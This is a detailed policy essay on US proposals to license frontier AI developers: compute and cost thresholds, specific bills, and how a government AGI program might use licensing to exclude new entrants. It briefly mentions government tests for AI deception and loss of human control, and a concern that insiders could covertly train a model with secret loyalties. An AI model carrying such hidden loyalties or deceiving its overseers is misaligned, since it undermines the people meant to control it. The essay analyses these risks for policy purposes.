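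The framework reads more like a shall-issue license than a may-issue one. Its conditions concern how a developer runs its business, and it includes no test of whether the country needs another AI company, which is close to the test that kept new airlines out for 40 years. But it does not require the regulator to license every company that meets the conditions, so a bill based on it could have created either kind of license.

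Under a shall-issue bill, a start-up would have had to pay for four compliance programs, perhaps undergo an audit, and wait for an unknown period, but it could have sued if the agency then refused it a license. The same spending would have given it only a chance of approval under a may-issue bill.

### Were incumbents asking for a barrier?

At the hearing, Marcus warned of rules that accomplished little except to "keep out the little players". In November 2023, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues applied this suspicion to the companies asking for licenses. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, they suggested that these companies might benefit from licensing and that their real motive could be "the risk of growing competition". They also noted that the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022.

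The evidence about motives is weak. The lobbying figures predate nearly all of the debate over licensing frontier models and do not show what the organizations wanted. IBM, as much an incumbent as any company at the hearing, opposed a new agency. Marcus, who sat next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's fears about AI seemed sincere. Licensing can create the same barrier whether or not the people who request it are sincere.

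Guha and colleagues' longer article cites evidence on the barrier to entry, mostly from medicine. One study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. Another found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. These findings show that heavily regulated markets can be hard to enter, but they do not separate the cost of approval from the cost of developing the product.

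Open-source developers had a more specific complaint. In June 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about the leak of its LLaMA model and the danger of misuse. Anderljung and colleagues considered open release an important public good, but thought developers might need to withhold potentially dangerous frontier models until they could show that deploying them was safe. Guha and colleagues replied that openness also helps outsiders find flaws, as it has in cybersecurity, and that licensing could make this harder.

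*Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a blog post, called prior approval "massively onerous" and credited open-source work with most recent progress in AI safety. It argued that regulation should favor new entrants because spreading power among more developers seemed safer. Open-source work's share of safety progress is hard to measure. But open-source developers would probably have had the most difficulty getting a license because, unlike companies that keep their weights private, they cannot withdraw a faulty model after releasing it.

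### Whether an agency could make it work

Guha and colleagues also doubted that the government could run a licensing system. They expected that setting up an agency and writing its standards would take months, if not years. They reported that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs took government jobs. Developers also change their models often, and a regulator would have to decide which updates required a new license. Each new application could mean another wait, which would be especially hard on a start-up with only one product.

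The FDA's experience with licensing AI was more encouraging. By August 2024, it had approved 950 medical devices that used AI and was exploring ways to approve certain future updates in advance. However, a device that reads X-rays has a known purpose that the regulator can test. Guha and colleagues thought the FDA's methods and timelines might not suit frontier models, which people can use for many different purposes.

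Supporters replied that only a few very large training runs would need a license. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained on a very large amount of compute, and cited an estimate of 10^26 operations, perhaps more than anyone had used by then. An agency with a small expert staff might well be able to review a handful of such models, and it would have no reason to bother most start-ups, which adapt existing models or build much smaller ones.

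Guha and colleagues doubted that the number would stay small. Better algorithms were allowing small models to match larger ones, and licensing criteria broad enough to cover those small models could overwhelm the agency. The limit that supporters described in their reply was also missing from the framework.

Even with such a limit, the reply would not have addressed the concern about new frontier developers. Licensing only the five largest developers would spare thousands of start-ups, but a sixth company trying to catch up would still have to apply. The smaller the licensed group, the more easily the government could decide case by case who joined it.

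### No law followed

The framework had influential support at first. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "a strong and positive step", and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted news reports that a bill would follow. CSET's director had told a House committee in June that the government might need a new agency to license AI software.

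Congress never enacted the framework, which AGORA still lists as a proposal. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, issued in late 2023, imposed reporting requirements but no licensing requirement on developers of models more advanced than any that then existed. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a new bill on the subject in 2025.

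## 2023–2024: Choosing what triggers the license

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have covered "sophisticated" models without defining the word. A workable law needs a trigger that companies can apply to themselves, and that trigger largely determines which new developers need permission. Over the next fifteen months, most American proposals used training compute, usually with a description of what the model could do. The alternatives were the cost of the training run, the size of the company, or a decision by an official.

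### The line at 10^26 operations

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of October 30, 2023, supplied the number that later proposals copied, but its basic definition concerned capability. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order covered general models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed very well, or could be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health.

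The order also set an initial compute threshold, which was much easier to apply. Developers had to inform the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024). Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, as did cloud providers when foreign customers were involved in such training runs.

An entrant that filed its report could go ahead without permission. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Grok 3 was the first model to cross the threshold, in February 2025. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records that President Trump had already revoked the order on January 20. Elon Musk had founded xAI, the developer of Grok 3, less than two years earlier, so the first company to need a license under this trigger might well have been a newcomer.

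### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of reaching a compute threshold is the number of operations divided by what one chip performs in an hour, multiplied by the hourly rent. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023, sustains about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour and would take 20,000 chips about 145 days. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* gave a consistent estimate in 2024 of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

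The cost of a training run is proportional to the number of operations it uses. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations, the threshold proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill of 2026, costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^24 costs $1.4 million.

Newer chips change the result less than one might expect. Nvidia's B200 has a rated peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 31 million chip-hours. Rental prices vary widely by contract, but at an assumed $4 per chip-hour the run costs about $123 million. Each additional dollar per hour adds $31 million. Less precise arithmetic can roughly double the chip's speed, which would cut the cost to about $62 million.

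Start-ups can now raise far more than this. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. A $123 million training run would use about 6 percent of that, though a developer also pays for experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. A run of 10^27 operations would cost $1.2 billion, most of the money raised. Still, a license required at 10^26 operations would apply to start-ups that investors already fund, while the thousands that adapt existing models or train small ones would mostly stay below the threshold.

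### Cost, capability, size and designation

A cost trigger is based on the price of the training run. The final version of SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. The bill created no license, but its trigger was useful for small companies because, as computing gets cheaper, a run of a given size eventually drops below $100 million without anyone amending the law. A run of exactly 10^26 operations reaches that price when the older chip costs $1.44 an hour, or when the newer one costs about $3.24. The bill used market prices. If each company counted its own costs instead, a start-up that paid full price could need a license for the same run that an incumbent carried out at a discount.

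A capability trigger applies to a model based on what it can do, however little it cost to train. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of SB 1047 also covered models that developers projected would match the benchmark performance of models above the compute threshold. This would cover a new developer whose better algorithms let it compete with frontier models at a fraction of the cost. But the developer would have to predict its model's performance to know whether the law applied.

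Official tests can determine whether a model triggers the license only once the model exists. President Trump's June 2026 order uses classified government tests to identify "covered frontier models", but it does not establish formal licensing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

The Carnegie Endowment paper proposes a trigger based on the company, such as its total annual spending on AI research or compute. Other laws and bills combine compute with revenue. California's SB 53, for example, singles out developers of very compute-intensive models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Like the 2023 proposal to license "dominant" platforms, a revenue test does not cover a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. A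 revenue test would, however, cover a large retailer attempting its first frontier model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would not license developers, has a similar gap in its middle tier. It defines a "large" frontier developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A start-up that had spent $1.5 billion but had no revenue would not count as large, although it could still count as a frontier developer.

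Designation lets an official apply the rules to a model that the numerical tests miss. Under the European Union's AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risks" face extra duties but need no license. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, explains that a model falls into this category if technical assessments show high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

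Designation is the hardest trigger for an investor to predict. It could also undermine a shall-issue license, because the agency would choose who had to apply even if it could not refuse a qualified applicant. A company below the compute threshold might have to wait for approval while a similar competitor did not.

Three imaginary start-ups show how much the choice of trigger matters. A "big spender" has raised $2 billion, has no revenue, and plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $280 million on the older chip. An "efficient" company matches frontier models with a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, which costs about $42 million. An "adapter" spends $5 million improving a frontier model whose weights another company has published.

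| Trigger | Big spender | Efficient company | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations | Caught | Missed | Missed, unless the original training counts |
| Over $100 million in compute | Caught | Missed | Missed, unless the original training counts |
| Frontier-level test results | Caught, after training | Caught, after training | Caught, possibly before it has changed anything |
| Over $500 million in annual revenue | Missed | Missed | Missed |
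| Designation | If an official acts | If an official acts | If an official acts |

### Four permits for one model

On April 9, 2024, the Center for AI Policy published a complete draft bill for Congress. A developer of a "high-concern" system would have needed separate permits for its hardware, for training, for possessing the weights and for deployment. The developer would have had to reapply after any substantial change, such as adding a feature that the training permit did not mention. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*.

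The bill used both compute and capability to decide which rules applied. Systems trained with less than 10^24 operations initially faced no restrictions. Above that threshold, a developer had to register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks, the developer had to stop training and report it as high-concern. Systems at or near the frontier also counted as high-concern. At $1.4 million for 10^24 operations, even a modest start-up could have crossed the first threshold, but it would have had to register rather than ask permission.

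Permits would have been largely discretionary. The agency would have scored each application on factors that included the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. New companies lack the record of safely trained models that an incumbent can cite. Although thezvi supported much of the bill, he warned that this discretion could become a way of "generally locking out newcomers". The bill also exempted existing systems, which would have helped companies that already had one.

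Other provisions would have made entry easier. Panels of three randomly chosen officials would have decided applications within 60 days, and a rejected company could have appealed to a board and then to the courts. The bill would also have helped small businesses with fees and provided a form of less than two pages for specialized systems such as weather forecasting. None of this would have helped a start-up planning to publish a frontier model's weights. By thezvi's count, such a model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria, largely because its developer could not trace, monitor or shut down other people's copies.

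A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a much narrower draft. It exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training and required independent audits before the government issued a deployment permit. Under the B200 assumptions above, $1 billion buys about 8 × 10^26 operations, so a start-up could have trained a model well above Biden's threshold without a permit. The four-permit bill could have stopped that start-up before it assembled its chips.

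### From a license to a veto

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King released a framework on April 16, 2024. It would apply only to models "still yet to be developed", according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were also either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

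Developers would have had to notify the government before training, but would not have needed approval to start. They would have had to protect the model against theft during development and obtain a license before release. The license would have come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open publication, and a riskier one only for sale to vetted customers. An entrant with a restricted license could therefore be unable to sell to most of its market.

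Under the framework, reviewers could consider only whether a developer had adequate safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. An agency could not lawfully have refused a company because the country already had enough AI developers or because the government was building its own model. However, one option was to assign the reviews to the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories. If those laboratories hosted a government AI program, the department would have been reviewing its own competitors.

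In December, the four senators and a fifth, Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. A "sense of Congress" provision in its preamble stated that new requirements should "not bar new entrants who will help drive innovation and discovery". Such provisions only express an opinion, so a rejected company could not enforce it.

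The bill kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the license with weaker requirements. Under the full text, which AGORA reproduces, a developer would evaluate its model with a test designed by a new Commerce Department office, notify the office and submit the results before release. The office could then start a review, which it would have to complete within 90 days. If it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, it could prohibit release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

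The bill created a veto rather than a license, because the bill itself would not have stopped the release if the office did nothing, although the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation. A rejected developer could get an explanation, then a second review and an appeal to the Secretary, each with a 90-day limit. A company that went through the first review, the second review and the appeal could lose about nine months. During training, developers would also have had to follow government standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming (deliberately probing a model for dangerous behavior) and report on how they did so. But the office could prohibit only release outside the developer's custody, so an entrant that met those standards could train a model and use it internally while it waited.

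American drug law began similarly. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and required clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness. A veto can become a demanding license once the agency and its testing procedures exist. The Senate bill died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

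### Approval before training and again before release

*Certified Safe*, which draws mainly on aircraft certification, would require permission twice. Any company planning a training run above a high compute threshold would first apply for a Training Authorization. Its application would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would develop, and show that the agreed safety and security measures were in place.

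During training, the regulator would monitor the run and work with the developer on a list of conditions for release and an experiment to test each one. The developer would carry out the experiments after training. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy it and which precautions had to continue.

Writing the conditions for each model would suit a company with an unusual design, which might otherwise have to meet standards written for a different one. But an entrant would learn the full conditions for release only after it had begun paying for the training run, and it would have to forecast its model's abilities without the earlier models that an incumbent can extrapolate from. The proposal sets no number for its threshold. One of the five major challenges it lists is that the threshold may fail to filter out safe models, and it recommends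 research into better filters.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, was more cautious about this approach. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell describe approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. For drugs, a company needs the FDA's clearance to begin human trials and its approval to sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell thought copying this system directly would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the approved product is hard to define. After approval, a pill keeps the same formula, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.

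### Training runs that are hard to classify

A developer may not know beforehand whether a training run will cross a compute threshold, because it knows the total only when training ends. Suppose a start-up plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and finds that the model is still improving. Training for about 11 percent longer would take the total to 10^26. *Certified Safe* counts planned compute, and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have made developers declare a maximum in advance. Under either rule, a cautious company near the threshold might apply for a license it turned out not to need, or stop training early to stay below it.

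With a capability trigger, the uncertainty lasts at least until the developer has a partly trained model to test. *Certified Safe* reports that some abilities, such as solving difficult math problems, have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, although researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Monthly testing would catch such abilities partway through a run, but stopping the run is expensive. A start-up that rents 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays about $1 million a day. If it had to wait 60 days for a permit, the delay would cost about $58 million unless it found other work for the chips.

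Fixed test scores also become easier to reach. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, scored 32 percent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25 percent. By 2024, Gemini Ultra had scored 90 percent. In about five years, a trigger of 80 percent would have gone from far above frontier models' scores to below them.

Reinforcement learning makes it less clear which operations count as training. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and the training software adjusts its weights to favor whatever worked. A developer might use 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which exceeds 10^26 only if the two stages are counted together. The Center's 2024 bill counted compute in the "final training run", so a developer could argue that the stages were separate. The U.S. House of Representatives bill removes this ambiguity by counting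 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications together with the original run.

That total still leaves out the computing a model does when it answers questions, and none of these compute thresholds would count it. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each question, trying several approaches and choosing the best, without changing its weights. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might then outperform one trained with twice as many.

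Fine-tuning someone else's model can require very little compute, and the proposals treated it in opposite ways. SB 1047 put no obligations on a company that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. At $2 an hour on the older chip, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, enough to change a model substantially. The Romney bill defined a developer to include anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model. A start-up that spent $50,000 adapting a published model could have faced the same evaluation before release as the company that spent $140 million training it.

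### Moving the line

A threshold fixed in law covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will end up covering far more, citing projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better training methods create the opposite problem because they let capable models stay below the threshold.

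The proposals differed in who could update their rules. Under the Romney bill, the Commerce Department would have recommended changes every two years, but only Congress could adopt them. Similarly, the California Department of Technology gathers comments from industry, academics and open-source developers and sends recommendations to the state legislature. The Center's 2024 bill let the agency itself change technical thresholds by regulation. The bill also required an annual check that the thresholds for high-concern systems were adequate, but thezvi objected that the agency should also have to check whether they were still necessary.

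Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the official in charge must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them but not lower them. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after publication. A new developer could plan a training run below the threshold knowing that the agency could not later lower it, although Congress still could.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the license is for. An agency worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, would want to lower it as training becomes more efficient. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same capability, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. At today's prices, the cheapest covered run would fall from $140 million to about $15 million, and many more small companies would need a license.

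An agency interested only in the frontier would raise the threshold as the largest models grew. If the threshold rose fourfold a year, it would reach 1.6 × 10^27 after two years, and training at that level would cost more than $2 billion at the same prices. Small developers could build models as large as recent frontier models without a license. Those that raised enough money to match the leaders' compute would still need one, just as they were about to compete with them.

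## 2024–2025: Licensing as protection for a government AI program

The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 assumed that private companies would keep building frontier models under government supervision. In 2024 a separate debate began over whether the government should run or direct the most advanced work itself. Advocates of a national program wrote much more about its budget, security and purpose than about private companies that stayed outside it or were founded later.

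### What the plans for a national program say about outsiders

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government was more likely to form a joint venture with labs and cloud providers than to own the labs, and that the venture would work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

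Aschenbrenner thought that plans to license frontier AI rested on a "category error". He believed the government would never let a start-up build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, so licensing start-ups to do so made little sense. But he did not explain what would legally stop a start-up from trying. He expected rising costs and secret algorithms to leave two or three leading developers, and assumed that they would join the government program. He noted in a footnote that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. The same rule for AI would exclude outsiders completely, but he did not propose such a law. He expected private companies, including some that had not joined the program, to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

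In November 2024, Congress received similar advice from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which it had created to study relations with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". The Defense Department would also give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for defense orders, which obliges suppliers to fill them first.

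The recommendation does not include a license or any limit on private development, and its phrase "and others" would allow a newcomer to win a contract. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested the program, told Axios (2025) that it would have to consist of "contract vehicles with AI companies", with the details left to the executive branch. He compared it to both the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project built its bombs before Congress created a legal monopoly on atomic energy.

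Belfield thought full nationalization very unlikely, because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. His partnership of governments and companies, modeled partly on the F-35 fighter program, would absorb the remaining private projects late in its development. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, but private developers would not be absorbed by "banning" them from frontier training. A company that declined to join could train smaller models or build on the partnership's. Belfield also proposed government approval of individual training runs, but for safety rather than to protect the partnership.

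The government could also gain control without a merger, a process known as soft nationalization. It would add powers one at a time as its security concerns grew, from reporting rules and staff clearances to seats on company boards, approval of large training runs and, at the extreme, majority ownership. Licensing would be one of these powers, aimed mainly at existing labs. But if Congress created a license for safety reasons and the government later merged the leading labs, the government would already have the power to block new competitors by denying them a license.

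### Plans that would restrict rivals

The clearest calls for exclusion concern international projects. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Members would "ban all frontier training runs outside of the project", although a more detailed part of the plan narrows this to frontier models for AI research. The project would contract with one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. Votes would depend on equity. The United States would get 52 percent of the equity, and the other founding democracies would share 15 percent. Outside companies could buy shares but would have no vote.

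MacAskill wanted at least a short-term monopoly so that the developer could slow down when AI began to improve itself rapidly. He thought being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. He acknowledged that a monopoly could reduce innovation and concentrate power. His argument does not transfer easily to a purely American program, because one of his main aims was to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence.

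A companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, comes closer to proposing a license. It would give the project a monopoly only on large training runs meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. In one version, companies "would need permission" for any run above a compute threshold. They would get it if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight, and agreed not to make AI meaningfully better at automating AI research. In the other, companies would need no permission, but building a large model with the forbidden abilities would be a crime. According to the note, the first version is more restrictive and the second is riskier.

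In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI efforts would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. They suggested, as one alternative, keeping several projects but requiring each to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. Such a license would regulate competition between developers without ending it.

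### The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department would offer classified tests for dangers such as loss of human control, use as a weapon, and deception by the system. Testers would include red teams with skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers.

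Developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over material needed for it, which could include their code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the model. Nobody could release a covered model outside their own custody, even by publishing its weights for free, without meeting these duties. Violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day.

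| | 2023 framework | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who runs it | A new independent oversight body | The Energy Department |
| What the developer needs | A license | Participation in the testing program |
| Main conditions | Four compliance programs | Supplying whatever material the department needs |

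The 2025 bill is weaker than a license. Training would remain legal without approval. The department would send the developer a report on the risks found in testing, but if the developer had cooperated, the bill gives the department no power to block the model's release over those risks. However, the bill defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the duty to participate might begin before there was a model to test.

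An entrant would face less delay than under most licenses but would have to disclose more, including its weights and training methods, which are probably its most valuable assets. The department that received them might later host a competing government program, and the bill does not restrict who else in the government could see this material or what they could use it for. But the bill would protect entrants from a sudden change in the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution.

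S. 2938 would also require the program to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing requirements and AI hardware monitoring. The department would therefore advise Congress on whether to license private developers and whether to nationalize them, although the bill does not connect the two. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and Congress had not passed it by February 2026.

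### Why a merged program might want a license

None of these proposals includes a domestic license that a merged American program would use to keep newcomers out. The following case for such a license is an inference from their separate arguments, not a published position. The replies to objections are also inferences, except those with a named source.

1. The main safety benefit of a merger is a lead large enough to let the program slow down when its models become dangerous.
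2. A merger does not remove the incentive to start another developer. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs.
3. Slowing down increases that incentive. If the program held back a finished model for six months, a newcomer could use the time to catch up and sell to the customers who were waiting.
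4. The program's contracts would bind only the companies that signed them. The government could buy each newcomer, but investors would then have a reason to fund more of them.
5. The government would therefore need legal power over companies that had never agreed to anything. A complete ban on outside training would provide it, but a license could also allow large training runs that did not threaten the program's lead.

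The second step is weaker than it looks, because a newcomer is unlikely to get half the market. Suppose AGI brings in $300 billion and costs $100 billion to train. Two equal competitors would each receive $150 billion, but a late entrant with a tenth of the market would receive $30 billion and lose $70 billion. Investors might still fund it in the hope of a larger share later, as they often do with start-ups.

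The need for a license also depends on how long the program wants to pause. Suppose its largest run is three times the size of an entrant's, the lower of MacAskill's two figures. If the entrant's compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the industry trend Salvador reported, the entrant will catch up in about nine and a half months. If the difference is tenfold, catching up will take about 20 months. The program could rely on its lead for a three-month pause in either case, but a two-year pause would last longer than either lead. An entrant with better algorithms would catch up sooner. A program whose own models sped up its research before the pause might have longer.

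The case is therefore strongest for a program that expects to stop for a long time. It also requires a may-issue license, and the government would still have to detect unlicensed training and deal with companies that moved abroad.

### A licensor with models of its own

Under such a license, the government would judge applications from its own competitors. It would have the same reason to refuse them as the Atomic Energy Commission once had. A merger would make this conflict harder to manage. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government and a single project to become less independent of each other, partly because the President can pay closer attention to one project than to several.

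Congress could separate the two roles, as it did for nuclear power in 1974, and give applicants clear criteria, deadlines and appeals. These changes would suit a license meant only to ensure safety, but every improvement in fairness would make a license meant to protect the program less effective. Supporters of such a license would have to openly defend its bias as necessary to keep the lead. They would also need Congress to make protecting the program a lawful ground for refusal. Otherwise, a qualified company could argue in court that the agency had rejected it for a reason the statute did not allow.

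The government could acquire a conflict of interest by owning shares in AI companies, without merging them. On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case days earlier. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, which invest on the government's behalf. A 5 percent stake would not give the government control, but the government would lose money if a company it licensed took business from the incumbents and lowered their value. If the incumbents were worth $2 trillion together, the stake would be worth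 $100 billion, and an entrant that reduced their value by a tenth would cost the government $10 billion.

### Entrants that meet the conditions

A careful, well-funded entrant could meet ordinary safety conditions such as testing, incident reporting and protection against theft. Meeting them would take time and money but would not keep the entrant out. The government program would then face a safe competitor, which might be better than a reckless one but could still push the program to hurry.

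Some license conditions could exclude a careful company while appearing neutral. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. The highest levels are meant to stop theft by foreign governments, and he thought companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach them. Aschenbrenner thought a private company probably could not reach them alone. If a license required such high security, the government could choose its licensees by choosing whom to help. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't secure several projects, so a refusal to help would be a policy choice.

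The companion Forethought note proposes a different kind of permission. A company could get a license and sell a large model for forecasting or cancer screening, but only if it gave up the AI research ability that could let it overtake the project. This is a promising compromise for safety, since the public would keep many of the benefits of competition. But a model that is very good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, and a reader commented under the note that it would be hard to draw a clear line. A strict regulator could use the condition to refuse almost any general-purpose model, while a lenient one could admit a full rival.

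### Losing a check and a fallback

Competitors have the technical knowledge to notice wrongdoing in a government program and a reason to expose it. Hadshar and Davidson argue that without competitors, insiders could more easily give a model secret loyalties by covertly training it to serve particular people. They also expect the public to get worse access to advanced AI, because a single project would have little commercial pressure to sell its best models widely or cheaply.

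A licensing requirement would make these problems last longer. If new developers could still enter the field, a merged program that overcharged its customers or abused its position would attract competitors, who might reduce some of the harm. Licensing would keep those newcomers out just when the existing competitors had disappeared.

A monopoly would also leave no substitute if the program failed. Belfield admits that the F-35, one of his models for a partnership, is notorious for running late and over budget. Fighter pilots could keep flying older aircraft during the delays. But if a government AI program stalled after private frontier training had been illegal for several years, the country might have nobody ready to take over.

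Supporters could reply that competition can continue inside the program. MacAskill's plan allows for several contractors, and Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt a central project's models and compete to sell them. But they also warn that officials could later abandon these arrangements, which would depend on policy rather than on companies fighting for survival. An expiry date might be a better safeguard. MacAskill's draft treaty would replace its interim arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Congress could extend the expiry date of a domestic license, however, and by then the program would have considerable influence over Congress.

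The more dangerous a race would be, the more monopoly is worth accepting. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. They acknowledge that greater danger from AI could outweigh their concern about concentrated power, and they call their overall conclusion very uncertain. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent might reasonably accept a licensed monopoly that Hadshar and Davidson would reject. But that person would also need to believe that a government program would use its lead to slow down, and the commission's call for a program "dedicated to racing" gives little reason to expect this.

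### Doing the same job with chips or staff

The government might not need licensing to keep out new developers if it controlled the supplies they had to buy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the President's powers over supplies under the Defense Production Act "may enable a de-facto ban" on frontier training outside a government project. Belfield interprets the act more narrowly, as a way to make companies complete government orders before others. Under that reading, a new developer could still buy any chips left over, though there might be none for a long time.

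Denying an entrant only the newest chips is a fairly weak barrier. At the rental prices assumed earlier, an entrant limited to Nvidia's older H100 instead of the B200 would need more than twice as many chips to finish a run on the same schedule, but would pay only about 14 percent more. Exclusion from several generations of chips would be a much stronger barrier, especially for the largest runs. Belfield's plan would weaken even that barrier, because the partnership could sell its older chips after using them.

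Chip controls also affect organizations that pose no threat to the program's lead. If the program bought the entire supply, it would harm many hospitals, banks and small AI companies that use the same chips. A license requirement could apply only to the few companies planning very large training runs. The government could also combine licensing with chip controls by letting only developers that submit to oversight accumulate enough chips for frontier training, as Belfield suggests for safety regulation.

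The government would find it harder to maintain control over staff. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave" for the core team of a government project. If the program also classified its methods, an entrant might have money and chips but lack the latest techniques. But secrecy rules would not cover researchers who had left before the merger or had never worked at the merged labs. Belfield warns that the strictest security could severely damage recruitment and retention. Some of the best researchers might then prefer to work for the entrant.

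A start-up has to rent chips and hire researchers, so these controls might stop it even without a licensing requirement. They would have less effect on a large technology company left out of the merger, because it might already own data centers and employ AI staff. A licensing requirement would add the most protection against that kind of company.

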